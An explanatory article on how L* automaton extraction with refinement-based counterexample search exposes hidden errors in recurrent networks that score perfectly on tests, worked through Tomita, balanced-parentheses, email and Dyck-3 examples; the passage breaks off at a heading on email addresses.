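# Hidden errors in recurrent networks with perfect test accuracy, found by query-based automaton extraction

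## Networks that classify strings, and learning an automaton by asking questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe a neural network for recognising simple email addresses. It classified all 2,000 strings in its test set correctly, but it also accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign.

They found that string by running a learning algorithm called L\* on the trained network. L\* builds a small machine that imitates the network, and a person can inspect any string on which the two disagree. The method suits recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. Most of what follows requires a little formal language theory and a clear understanding of what a test score measures.

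### Strings, languages and finite automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them (the empty string, which has no symbols, counts). A language is any set of strings. For example, the strings of 0s and 1s that don't contain 000 form a language, and so do valid email addresses.

The target language is the set of strings a network's designers wanted it to accept, and the network language is the set the trained network accepts. A network error is a string that is in one language but not the other. Several papers call such a string an "adversarial input", although it can arise without any tampering.

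A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is a machine with finitely many states. One is the starting state, and some of them are accepting. For each state and each symbol, a fixed rule gives the next state. The machine reads a string from left to right and accepts it if the last state it reaches is an accepting one. This DFA accepts exactly the strings without 000:

| State | What the string so far looks like | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
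|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | does not end in 0 | B | A | yes |
| B | ends in a single 0 | C | A | yes |
| C | ends in 00 | D | A | yes |
| D | has contained 000 | D | D | no |

On 00100, the machine goes through states A, B, C, A, B, C and accepts. On 10001, it goes through A, A, B, C, D, D and rejects. Four states are enough for strings of any length because the machine only has to track how many 0s it has just read.

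A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its strings. Each regular language has one smallest DFA, the minimal DFA, and its number of states is a natural measure of how complicated the language is.

### Recurrent networks as acceptors

A recurrent neural network also moves from state to state as it reads, but its state is a list of real numbers, the state vector or hidden state. If $h_{t-1}$ is the vector before symbol number $t$ and $x_t$ is a numerical code for that symbol, the update is

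$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Training sets the function $g$ and a second function $f$, which turns the final vector into "accept" or "reject". Weiss and colleagues call the pair an RNN-acceptor. Earlier work on extracting automata generally used second-order networks, in which $g$ works on products of state values and input values. Weiss and colleagues used two other designs that are more common in practice. The long short-term memory (LSTM) has a separate memory vector and uses learned gates to control what enters, stays in and leaves it. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler and applies its gates to a single state vector.

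An acceptor is a deterministic machine much like a DFA, except that nobody can list its states. A new string can always lead to a vector that no earlier string produced. Computers store numbers to finite precision, so the set of vectors is technically finite, but it is still too large to list. Just separating positive from negative values in each coordinate of a 50-number vector gives $2^{50}$ regions, about a thousand trillion.

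*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that if two strings lead to exactly the same vector, they still share a vector after the same symbols are added to both, so they can safely count as one state. But Kolen argued in 1994 that nearly equal vectors may drift apart exponentially as the network reads on.

The network language may not be regular. Blair and Pollack (1997), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, note that trained recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton matches, and that such a language may be the simpler way for a small network to fit its training data.

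### The languages the networks had to learn

The most common benchmark is a set of seven small regular languages over the symbols 0 and 1. Tomita introduced them in *Dynamic construction of finite automata from examples using hill-climbing* (1982), and researchers still use them. For example, *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) trains language models on two of the seven. The definitions below follow Weiss and colleagues, and the state counts include the "dead" state, from which no further symbols can lead to acceptance.

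| Tomita language | Strings it contains | In | Out | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 111 | 110 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 1010 | 101 | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s anywhere after it | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 | 00100 | 10001 | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 0110 | 010 | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 000 | 001 | 3 |
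| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty | 0110 | 1010 | 5 |

Several papers, including *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), define the third language by the rule that when a run of 1s has odd length, the run of 0s following it must have even length. Read literally, this constrains only the 0s directly after the 1s, so 100110 belongs to the language. The formula that Weiss and colleagues print excludes 100110, because the single 1 at the start has a single 0 later in the string. Whether a network that accepts 100110 has made an error depends on which definition its trainers used.

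The seven Tomita languages also differ in what share of strings they contain. Tomita 1 contains one string of each length, which at length 15 is one in 32,768. Tomita 5 contains half of all strings of any even length. A purely random sample of long strings will therefore include many that a Tomita 5 network should accept and many that it should reject, but almost none that a Tomita 1 network should accept.

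The second target is balanced parentheses, over an alphabet of 28 symbols, the letters a to z and the two parentheses. A string belongs if its parentheses can be paired off, each opening one with a later closing one, with none left over. Letters don't affect membership. For example, `a(b)c` belongs and `)(` does not.

This language is not regular. Suppose some DFA accepted it. Because the DFA has finitely many states, it must reach the same state after $i$ opening parentheses as after $j$, for some $i \neq j$. If $i$ closing parentheses follow in each case, the DFA either accepts both strings or rejects both, but only the first is balanced.

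A context-free grammar can generate the language with recursive rules. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) uses balanced parentheses to illustrate such grammars, which are strictly more powerful than finite automata. A DFA can still recognize the language up to a fixed nesting depth $d$, using $d+2$ states: one for each depth from 0 to $d$, and a dead state.

The email language uses 38 symbols: the letters, the ten digits, @ and the full stop. It is regular, and Weiss and colleagues specify it with this pattern:

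`[a-z][a-z0-9]*@[a-z0-9]+.(com|net|co.[a-z][a-z])`

The pattern matches a letter, any number of letters or digits, an @, at least one more letter or digit, and then .com, .net or .co. with a two-letter ending. The paper lists 0@m.com as a valid address even though the pattern requires a letter first, so the labels used in training may have been looser than the printed rule. Either way, "25.net" is invalid because it has no @.

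### What 100% accuracy reports

To train an acceptor, researchers usually divide strings with known labels into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, and the validation set (called the development set in some papers) to decide when to stop training and which run to keep. They hold back the test set until the end, so that it measures performance on strings that had no influence on the network.

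An accuracy of 100% on the test set means that the network made no mistakes on those strings. Whether that result extends to other strings depends on how the test strings were chosen. Random strings almost never form valid email addresses or balanced parentheses, so for these languages Weiss and colleagues wrote functions that generate valid strings, and made many of the invalid ones by altering a few characters of valid ones. They drew the test set from the same source as the training set. The email alphabet allows about three billion strings of exactly six symbols, including "25.net", and a test set of 2,000 strings can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

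A sampled accuracy depends on the distribution of the test strings as well as on the network, and changing that distribution can change the score a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained a network on Tomita 3 with strings of 3 to 15 symbols. After 70 passes through the training data, it classified every test string in that range correctly, but only 86% of a sample of 200-symbol strings.

### Learning a language by asking about it

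Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, approached languages from another side. Instead of receiving a pile of labelled examples, the learner picks its own questions and puts them to a teacher who knows the language. L\* is her algorithm for this setting, and it uses two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether one given string is in the language.
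- An equivalence query puts forward a whole DFA, the hypothesis, and asks whether it accepts exactly the teacher's language. If it does not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string on which the hypothesis and the language disagree.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) calls a teacher who can answer both membership and equivalence queries "minimally adequate". Membership queries alone can never identify the language, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers (lecture notes, University of Warsaw).

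Counterexamples matter too, because they can save the learner many queries. Suppose the language consists of one secret string of $n$ binary digits, which a DFA with $n+2$ states can recognise. Angluin shows that if the teacher answers a wrong hypothesis with only "no", the learner may need $2^n - 1$ queries, which is over a million for a 20-digit string. A single counterexample can reveal the string.

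The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give a version of L\* compact enough to run by hand. The learner keeps a list of access words, one for each state it has discovered, and a list of test words, which are endings that tell states apart. It treats two strings as reaching the same state as long as every test word gets the same answer when added to the end of either one. The language without 000 again serves as an example.

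1. Both lists start with only the empty string. The empty string, 0 and 1 all belong to the language, so nothing separates them, and the first hypothesis has a single state and accepts everything. The teacher replies with the counterexample 000.
2. The learner now looks for the point along 000 where its hypothesis goes astray. The hypothesis treats "0" like the empty string, yet adding 00 to the empty string gives a member and adding 00 to "0" does not. So "0" becomes an access word and 00 a test word. The new hypothesis has two states, both accepting, and still accepts everything. The teacher can return 000 a second time.
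3. The same check now separates "0" from "00", with the ending 0 as the new test word. Further membership queries show that 000 behaves like none of the three access words, so it becomes a fourth. The resulting hypothesis is the four-state DFA tabulated earlier, and the teacher says yes.

The process must stop because the number of access words is limited. Any two access words differ on some ending, so no DFA for the language can send them to the same state. There can therefore never be more than $m$ access words, where $m$ is the number of states in the minimal DFA. Each counterexample adds at least one access word, so the learner asks at most $m$ equivalence queries. The number of membership queries is at most about $m^2(1+k) + m\log_2 n$, where $k$ is the size of the alphabet and $n$ is the length of the longest counterexample. For any regular language, L\* therefore finds the correct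 DFA in time polynomial in $m$, $n$ and $k$, provided the teacher answers correctly.

Weiss and colleagues use a trained network as the teacher, so L\* learns the network language without using the target language. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string and checking its classification. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) describes answering equivalence queries as generally intractable for a neural network, and every practical method uses an approximation.

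Angluin's guarantee therefore no longer applies, because the network's language may not be regular and the teacher is no longer exact. A "yes" means only that the search found no disagreement. A counterexample is still reliable, because anyone can check it by running the network on it, but it need not be a network error. In the run above, 000 was a counterexample twice, and the teacher was right both times.

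### Extracting automata before 2018

Researchers had been extracting automata from recurrent networks since the early 1990s using a different method. In the usual procedure, as Wang and colleagues describe it, researchers run the network on many strings, record its state vectors, and group them into a finite number of regions. Each region becomes a state of the automaton, and the observed moves between regions become its transitions. A standard algorithm then merges redundant states.

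The methods differed mainly in how they grouped the vectors. Quantisation cuts each coordinate into equal intervals, which is simple, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. When Weiss and colleagues tried it with two intervals per coordinate, they often got automata with more than 60,000 states, which were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds. Clustering methods such as k-means group nearby vectors and scale much better, but someone has to choose the number of clusters beforehand.

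Clustering can also produce an automaton that is more accurate than the network. After only ten passes through the training data, the Tomita 3 network of Wang and colleagues was right on 99% of the short test strings and 9% of the 200-symbol ones, while the DFA they extracted from it made no errors. Such an automaton helps someone who wants to recover the rule behind the data, but it misleads someone looking for the network's mistakes, because the clustering has left them out.

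Both families of method are still in use. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) divides the field into active techniques, mostly extensions of L\*, and passive ones that work from recorded runs by clustering or by merging states. When L\* was applied to recurrent networks in 2018, extraction became able to correct itself. L\* produces a complete hypothesis from the first round on, and the search for counterexamples tests it against the network's classifications. Every state in the hypothesis is based on strings that the network has classified, so if the automaton for a five-state target language grows to dozens of states, the extra states reflect the network's behavior.

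## How a query exposes a network's error

L\* searches for disagreements between a hypothesis and a network, whereas a network error is a disagreement between the network and its target language. An extraction therefore involves three classifiers: the target language (T), the recurrent network (R) and the current hypothesis (H).

### What a counterexample shows

L\* never uses T, so a counterexample shows only that H and R disagree on a string, not which of them is wrong. Since every classifier either accepts or rejects the string, T's label matches exactly one of theirs.

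Weiss and colleagues encountered both cases with an LSTM they had trained on a counting language. Its alphabet is the letters a to z and the digits 1 to 5. A string belongs to the language if it contains all five digits in increasing order, with repeats allowed and letters anywhere. The network scored 100% accuracy on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings.

| Case | Example | H | R | T |
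|---|---|---|---|---|
| R is right and H is wrong | 512345 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| R is wrong and H is right | aca11 | rejects | accepts | rejects |

Both cases can also occur with every answer reversed. In all of these cases, L\* changes H until it agrees with R. This makes H a better description of the target after 512345 but a worse one after aca11.

Telling the cases apart requires a reference for T, such as a pattern, a checking program or a person who knows the rule. Without one, the number of counterexamples is a poor guide to how many errors the network makes. The search generated 14 counterexamples for the counting network, and five were network errors.

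If H equals the target automaton T, any counterexample to H must be a network error, because H classifies every string correctly. This happened with the counting network. L\* proposed the correct seven-state DFA after 9.5 seconds, and the search found the counterexample aca11 about 85 seconds later. Once L\* revised H to accept aca11, H no longer equaled T, so later counterexamples could also come from mistakes in H. Of the 12 that followed, four were network errors and eight were mistakes in the new hypotheses.

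A counterexample can also expose a network error before H is correct. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU network on simple lists in the JSON data format, again to 100% accuracy on both sets. L\* first produced a DFA that wrongly accepted lists with a missing last item. The next counterexample was two opening brackets, a comma and a closing bracket. The network accepted this string, which H correctly rejected even though it was still wrong about others.

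No counterexample can reveal a network error on a string that H also gets wrong. Finding such an error requires comparing H with T. If T is regular, this needs no sampling, because both are DFAs and a program can follow them in parallel through every pair of states they reach together. Running the network on any string where H and T differ then shows whether the network makes the same mistake as H.

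It matters which two classifiers an accuracy figure compares. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, report all three comparisons for networks trained on 27 regular languages. Two of their LSTMs gave these results:

| Target language | R agrees with T | H agrees with R | H agrees with T |
|---|---|---|---|
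| Tomita 5 (even number of 0s and of 1s) | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| Fifth symbol from the end is 1 | 99% | 68% | 68% |

Both extracted automata describe their target languages poorly. The first accurately copies a network that learned the wrong language. The second network was nearly right, but the automaton extracted from it is inaccurate. A DFA for that language needs 32 states, and the extraction had reached only 28, not all of them correctly connected, when it hit its ten-second limit.

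### A network with a single error

Tomita 1 is the language of strings that contain only 1s. Suppose a network accepts every string in this language and one other string, 1110. It will score 100% on any test set that doesn't include 1110.

L\* keeps the network's answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a string, each column for an ending, and each cell records whether the network accepts the string followed by the ending. Strings with identical rows count as the same state. *L\* Algorithm*, a write-up adapted from Angluin's 1987 paper, gives two conditions that the table must meet before the learner can propose a DFA:

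- **Closed.** Adding one symbol to any string in the table must give a row that matches an existing one. If it doesn't, the longer string joins the table as a new state.
- **Consistent.** If two strings have identical rows, adding the same symbol to both must keep their rows identical. If it doesn't, L\* adds a column for the ending that separates them.

On the example network, the process runs as follows.

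1. L\* begins with the empty string as its only row and its only ending. It asks about the empty string, 0 and 1, and the network rejects only 0. That makes 0 a new state, so L\* also asks about 00 and 01, and the network rejects both. The table is now closed after just five strings, none longer than two symbols. The first hypothesis has an accepting state, which it stays in as long as it reads 1s, and a dead state, which it enters on the first 0. This is the correct DFA for the target, so H equals T.

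2. H and R now differ on a single string out of infinitely many. If the search misses 1110, the extraction ends here with a perfect automaton for the target and no sign of an error. If the search finds 1110, L\* adds that string and all its prefixes to the table. The consistency rule then adds the endings 0, 1, 10 and 110. For example, 11 and 111 looked alike until now, but adding a 0 gives 110, which the network rejects, and 1110, which it accepts.

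The table now looks like this, with "yes" where the network accepts:

| String | no ending | 0 | 1 | 10 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 11 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1110 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 0 | no | no | no | no | no |
| *1111 (extension of 111)* | yes | no | yes | no | no |

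3. The first six rows all differ, so the second hypothesis has six states. The row for 1111 is the same as the row for the empty string, so H goes back to its starting state after four 1s. It therefore accepts 1110, as it should, but it also accepts seven 1s followed by a 0. The network rejects that string, and so does the target. The second counterexample is thus a hypothesis error, even though the first was a network error.

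4. L\* adds the new counterexample and its prefixes. The ending 1110 now separates the empty string from 1111, which becomes the seventh state. The third hypothesis agrees with the network on every string, so no counterexample remains.

The previous section ran a version of L\* on the language without 000. That version adds states one at a time and would need 1110 more than once here. It would still finish with the same seven states, because each regular language has only one minimal DFA.

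One can derive the number seven without running L\*. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) states the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result by which two strings share a state in the minimal DFA exactly when every ending has the same outcome after both. To count the states, one lists which endings the network would still accept after each string. In the table below, "1s" means a run of 1s of any length, including none.

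| State | Strings that lead to it | Endings the network still accepts | Next on 0 | Next on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | the empty string | 1s, or 1110 | G | B |
| B | 1 | 1s, or 110 | G | C |
| C | 11 | 1s, or 10 | G | D |
| D | 111 | 1s, or 0 | F | E |
| E | four or more 1s | 1s | G | E |
| F | 1110 | only the empty ending | G | G |
| G | all others | none | G | G |

The seven sets of endings are all different, so no two states can merge. Every state except G accepts.

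The target needs only two states because the number of 1s in a run doesn't affect which continuations are accepted. With the one wrong string, 1110, the number does matter. The automaton has to count the 1s up to three, in case a 0 comes next, and it needs separate states for having read more than three 1s and for having just read 1110. If the wrong string were $k$ 1s followed by a 0, the automaton would need $k+4$ states by the same argument, so a single wrong string of 21 symbols would turn a two-state automaton into one with 24 states.

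This growth is evidence of an error. L\* gives two strings separate states only if the network has classified them differently after the same ending was added to both. If H has more states than the minimal DFA for T, two strings with separate states in H must share a state in that DFA, so T classifies both the same way after any ending. The network classified them differently after at least one ending, so it is wrong about one of the two resulting strings. In the example, T treats 11 and 111 alike, but the network rejects 110 and accepts 1110.

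For the counting network, the last hypothesis before the 400-second limit had 118 states, while the target had seven. Weiss and colleagues also trained three small GRU networks on randomly generated languages, each with a five-state minimal DFA over an alphabet of five symbols. All three had perfect training scores and scored at least 99.9% on the validation strings. The extracted automata had 150, 93 and 5 states, so the first two networks certainly contained errors.

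Extraction also slows as the DFA grows, because each new state adds more strings to query. L\* cannot ignore an isolated exception. Weiss and colleagues report that when a network has failed to generalise, the search soon finds several errors, and L\* then builds a large DFA and runs out of time while refining it.

### Searching through the hidden states

The example depends on finding the string 1110. Random testing tries random strings, while model-guided testing builds test strings from the hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues introduced refinement-based search, which uses the network's state vectors.

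Like the older extraction methods, the search treats regions of the vector space as the states of a rough automaton, here called the abstraction. The first vector to land in a region determines whether that region accepts and where its transitions lead. If H and the abstraction both described the network correctly, they would be equivalent, so any difference between them means that at least one is wrong. Running the network shows which.

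1. **Start.** The search begins with the whole space as a single region.

2. **Explore in parallel.** It feeds strings to the network and to H together, starting with the empty string and adding one symbol at a time. For each string it notes the region that the network's vector falls in and the state that H has reached. It extends a string further only if that string was the first to reach its region, which keeps the exploration finite.

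3. **Check for a classification conflict.** If the network accepts a string that H rejects, or the reverse, that string is a counterexample and the search returns it.

4. **Check for a clustering conflict.** Sometimes two strings, $w_1$ and $w_2$, land in the same region but lead H to two different states. Because H is minimal, there is some ending $s$ after which those two states give different answers. H therefore accepts only one of $w_1s$ and $w_2s$, while the abstraction gives both the same answer. The search runs both on the real network. If the network disagrees with H about either of them, that string is a counterexample.

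5. **Split the region.** If the network agrees with H about both, the fault lies with the abstraction, because one region contains vectors that the network treats differently. The search splits that region and explores again.

6. **Finish.** If the exploration ends without a conflict, the search accepts H.

In the reverse of a clustering conflict, two regions correspond to one state of H. This is harmless because the abstraction doesn't have to be minimal.

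Weiss and colleagues split the region with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of points. They allow the boundary to curve, and use it to separate the vector that caused the conflict from the vectors already in the region, or from at least one of them if a clean separation fails. Each split adds exactly one region, however long the vectors are. This avoids the explosion in the number of regions that made quantisation impractical, because the search splits a region only when a conflict requires it.

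Extraction doesn't seem to require a particular classifier. Wickramasinghe and colleagues replaced the support vector machine with a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting vectors, which takes only simple arithmetic to compute. Extraction became significantly faster, and they report comparable accuracy.

On the example network, this search can succeed or fail. Suppose H is the correct two-state DFA. With only one region, the empty string and 0 immediately cause a clustering conflict. The network classifies both as H does, so the search splits the region. Suppose the split puts the vectors of accepted strings in one region and those of rejected strings in another. On the next pass, the string 1 lands in the same region as the empty string and matches the same state of H, so the search doesn't extend it. It checks 00 and 01, finds no conflict and accepts H.

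The search has then run exactly the five strings that L\* had already queried, and it never reaches 1110. It would reach that string only if 1, 11 and 111 each landed in a new region, so that it kept extending the run of 1s. Whether they do depends on how the network arranges its vectors and how finely the search has divided them.

### When the search stops too early

A coarse initial partition could lead the search to accept small, wrong automata, so Weiss and colleagues added two safeguards. First, the search checks every hypothesis against two known strings, one that the network accepts and one that it rejects, so it can't accept a DFA with a single state. Second, the first split cuts the space along the coordinates in which the conflicting vectors differ most, instead of adding just one region. With ten coordinates, this can create up to 1,024 regions.

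In later experiments, when they had no known strings to supply, Weiss and colleagues had the search try 100 random strings of up to ten symbols before accepting a hypothesis. For the example network, if every length from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the chance that these strings include 1110 is about 43%. If the network's one error were nine 1s followed by a 0, the chance of including it would be under 1%.

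They then measured how much the safeguards mattered, using 180 GRU and LSTM networks trained on 30 randomly generated languages. With a ten-coordinate first split and the random strings, the extracted DFAs agreed with their networks on every sampled string wherever the networks had perfect test scores. They repeated the extractions with a one-coordinate first split and no random strings. In most settings the average number of counterexamples fell almost to zero, so the search usually accepted its first hypothesis. Many of the resulting DFAs had fewer states than the target, and they agreed with their networks much less often.

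The safeguards don't always work either. In the original experiments, which used the ten-coordinate split, the search accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state language. The three automata in that group agreed with their networks on an average of 93% of strings of length 10. If the other two agreed perfectly, the two-state automaton agreed with its network on only about 79%.

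### What is certain and what is not

A badly wrong abstraction can cause the search to miss errors, but it never produces a false counterexample, because it only supplies strings to test and the network itself classifies them.

Weiss and colleagues conclude from this that every split of a region and every state of H follows from strings that the network has separated. H is therefore never more complicated than the network's own language. The guarantee for states does not extend to the transitions between them. In the example, all six states of the second hypothesis were real, but the transition from 111 back to the start was a guess based on a table with too few endings.

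There is no such guarantee when the search accepts a hypothesis, and Weiss and colleagues leave to future work a method that could provide one.

A fully general method may not exist. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent network that assigns probabilities to strings is equivalent to a given weighted automaton, whose transitions carry numbers. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and the common ReLU activation function, and assumes exact arithmetic. The paper lists as open a version of the question for DFAs, in which a probability threshold turns the network into an acceptor, although Wickramasinghe and colleagues cite it as showing that equivalence between a network and a DFA is undecidable.

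In practice, every search stops at a chosen limit. Wickramasinghe and colleagues test strings no longer than those in the training data, which means 15 symbols for a two-symbol alphabet. They also stop after ten seconds, after more than ten splits without a counterexample, or once the strings are more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample. They conclude that if a network has perfect training and test accuracy, the extracted DFA represents its target language precisely. Their results fit this conclusion, but a network whose first error comes at 16 symbols would produce the same results.

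An early stop is easy to notice when the extracted automaton is smaller than the target. It is much harder to notice when the two are equal, because the extraction then seems to confirm that the network is correct. In 36 of the 54 original experiments on random languages, the search ended with exactly the target automaton. This could happen either because the network had no errors or because the search missed them. Model-guided testing has since found errors in networks trained on the Tomita grammars after refinement-based search had accepted the correct automaton for them.

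## Balanced parentheses and email addresses: the first cases

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues reported the first hidden errors found by refinement-based search. Besides the counting and JSON networks, their examples were a GRU trained on balanced parentheses and an LSTM trained on email addresses. In 2024 they published an extended journal version, which adds a language model trained on three kinds of bracket.

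### Training data and scores

The researchers generated valid email addresses by joining two random sequences of two to eight symbols with an @ and adding an ending picked from .com, .net and all endings of the form .co.xy. To make invalid strings, they added, removed, changed or moved up to nine characters. According to the journal version, they also mixed in some random sequences.

| Network | Training strings | Where it scored 100% |
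|---|---|---|
| Parentheses, GRU | 44,697, of which 25,243 balanced | training set |
| Parentheses, LSTM | 44,816, of which 28,781 balanced | training set |
| Email addresses, LSTM | 40,000, half of them valid | training set and a test set of 2,000 strings |
| Three kinds of bracket, GRU | 50,000, all balanced | no accuracy score |

Only the email network had a perfect score on a test set in the usual sense. Half of its 2,000 test strings were valid.

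Weiss and colleagues also required the first three networks to correctly classify at least 99.9% of a set of uniformly random strings, with up to 1,000 strings for each of the lengths 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28. (The 2018 paper calls this a development set, and the journal version calls it a test set.) They did not control how many of these strings were valid. For the email language almost none would be, so a network that rejected everything would pass. For parentheses, few of the valid strings would contain any nesting. The parentheses networks had thus classified all their training strings correctly, along with nearly all of a set of random strings that were mostly easy.

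Each extraction could run for 400 seconds. The search began with a ten-coordinate split and two known strings, one valid and one invalid. The researchers compared this method with two baselines. The first was L\* with random sampling in place of the refinement-based search, given the same two strings. For each hypothesis, it tried up to 1,000 uniformly random strings of length 1, then of length 2, and so on, until the hypothesis and the network disagreed on one. The second was k-means clustering, which does not use L\*.

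### Parentheses, one level at a time

No DFA recognizes the language of balanced parentheses, so an extraction from a network that had learned it perfectly would never finish. Each hypothesis could be right only up to some nesting depth, and a deeper balanced string would always be a counterexample. Both networks behaved this way for most of the extraction.

L\* begins by asking about single symbols, and the networks reject both "(" and ")". At first nothing separates those two strings, so the hypothesis puts them in the same state, from which a closing parenthesis leads back to acceptance. It therefore accepts "))". The search returned that string in just over a second, and the next hypothesis was the correct three-state DFA for parentheses without nesting. The later counterexamples came in this order:

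| Counterexample | GRU, seconds | LSTM, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| `))` | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| `(())` | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| `((()))` | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 opening, 4 closing | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 opening, 5 closing | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 opening, 6 closing | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 7 opening, 7 closing | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 8 opening, 8 closing | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 9 opening, 9 closing | – | 14.0 |
| 8 opening, the letter v, 1 opening, 8 closing | 10.7 | – |

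In every balanced row, the network classified the string correctly and the hypothesis did not, so L\* extended the hypothesis by one nesting level. These strings contain no letters or side-by-side pairs of parentheses, because neither would have helped L\* improve the hypothesis.

The string in the last row opens nine parentheses and closes only eight, yet the GRU accepts it. The hypothesis, which was correct up to depth 8, rightly rejects it. The string has 18 symbols and nine levels of nesting, while the training data included strings of up to 73 symbols and nesting to depth 11. So the network did not fail because the string was longer or deeper than its training data.

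L\* then had to include the error in its next automaton, which still looked roughly like one for nested parentheses but no longer matched the language up to any nesting depth. Weiss and colleagues attribute the error to overfitting on the most deeply nested training strings.

The search found no error in the LSTM, but this is weak evidence that the LSTM had none. L\* ran out of time while processing the depth-9 counterexample. That string refuted the depth-8 hypothesis, the same stage at which the GRU's error appeared. The nine searches on the LSTM took only 47 of the 400 seconds, so L\* spent most of the time on its own table.

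### How much further the refinement-based search got

Weiss and colleagues compared the final automata with their networks on the training strings and recorded the greatest nesting depth at which a hypothesis still matched the parentheses language.

| Network | Search | Agreement with the network | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | refinement-based | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
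| LSTM | refinement-based | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

Random sampling took 33 seconds to find its only nested counterexample for the GRU, `(()i)ma`. For the LSTM, it took 58 seconds to reach depth 2 and another 232 seconds to reach depth 3. Random sampling never got close to the depth at which the GRU's error appeared.

The automata are less alike than their agreement figures suggest. A DFA that is correct up to depth 3 classifies every unbalanced string correctly, and every balanced one with no more than three levels. If the network classifies every training string correctly, the two can disagree on the training set only about deeper balanced strings. Agreement of 94.19% therefore means that about 2,600 of the LSTM's 44,816 training strings were balanced and had more than three levels. By the same reasoning, 99.98% means that only about nine were balanced and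 had more than eight. Most of the training strings were shallow or unbalanced, so even an automaton that fails on three nested pairs can score 87%.

The GRU's final automaton also scored 99.98%, although it contained a network error. The error could not be detected from that score.

With k-means, the researchers allowed up to 100 clusters. The best automata resembled the parentheses language up to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings. The network itself might reject those strings, because clustering may have merged vectors that the network treats differently. They are evidence against the network only if it also accepts them when it is run on them.

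Later methods learn grammars instead of DFAs, which removes the limit on depth. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) point out that an earlier method of this kind queries the network only on well-matched strings, which would hide the kind of error the GRU makes.

### A language model for three kinds of bracket

The journal version adds a language model, a two-layer GRU that predicts the next symbol and does not by itself accept or reject strings. Weiss and colleagues trained it on balanced strings of round, square and curly brackets mixed with the letters a, b and c. In this language, which they call Dyck-3, each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. For example, `{}a(b[])c` is in the language, but `([)]` is not.

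They turned the model into an acceptor with a 1% threshold. It accepts a string if the model assigns a probability of at least 1% to each symbol where it occurs, and to "end of string" after the last symbol.

The search returned 32 counterexamples, each in under three seconds. Most introduced a new way of nesting one pair of brackets inside another, such as `{()}` or `[{}]`. After 128 seconds, L\* had a 26-state hypothesis that accepted many of the correct nestings up to depth 3. The next counterexample, `[([])]`, is correctly balanced, but L\* took 68 seconds to process it, and the hypothesis grew to 47 states.

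The researchers then looked for a short string that led to one of the new accepting states, and found `[([a]])`. In this string, the second closing square bracket closes a round one, and the final round bracket closes a square one. They ran the GRU on the string, and it accepted. The search could not have returned this string as a counterexample to the new hypothesis, because the hypothesis and the network both wrongly accept it. A person who knew the target language had to find it by reading the automaton.

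The automaton also suggests where the network goes wrong. Letters should not affect which brackets are open, but after `[([` the letter `a` takes the automaton to a different state. The unbalanced string from the parentheses GRU also has a letter among its brackets, though Weiss and colleagues do not report whether that network accepts the string without it. The Dyck-3 network also wrongly accepts a later counterexample, which has two opening round brackets but only one closing one.

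This case is weaker evidence than the other two that a network with a perfect test score can still have errors. The network had no accuracy score, only an average prediction loss of about 1.7, so it had never appeared perfect on a test. Acceptance also means less here, because a wrong bracket is accepted if the network gives it just a 1% chance. A higher threshold might remove the error, but it could also make the acceptor reject more correct strings. The acceptor also rejects the empty string, which is balanced. The obvious explanation is that every training string had at least one symbol.

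Weiss and colleagues report no errors in one of their language models, an LSTM trained on strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's. With a threshold of 10%, the extraction gave correct automata up to $n = 20$ before time ran out.

A language model can also generate its own test strings, which is a stronger random baseline than uniform sampling. With strings of up to 100 symbols, this method found its first Dyck-3 counterexample in under a second, but that string had 57 symbols, and L\* did not produce another hypothesis within the 400 seconds. When the researchers capped the length at ten symbols, L\* went through 23 hypotheses. The last one accepted three closing square brackets followed by a curly one, which the network rejects. The network did not make the other mistakes they checked in that automaton either. Short counterexamples are easier for L\* to process, and Weiss and colleagues designed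 their own search to return the shortest one available.

### Email addresses without an @

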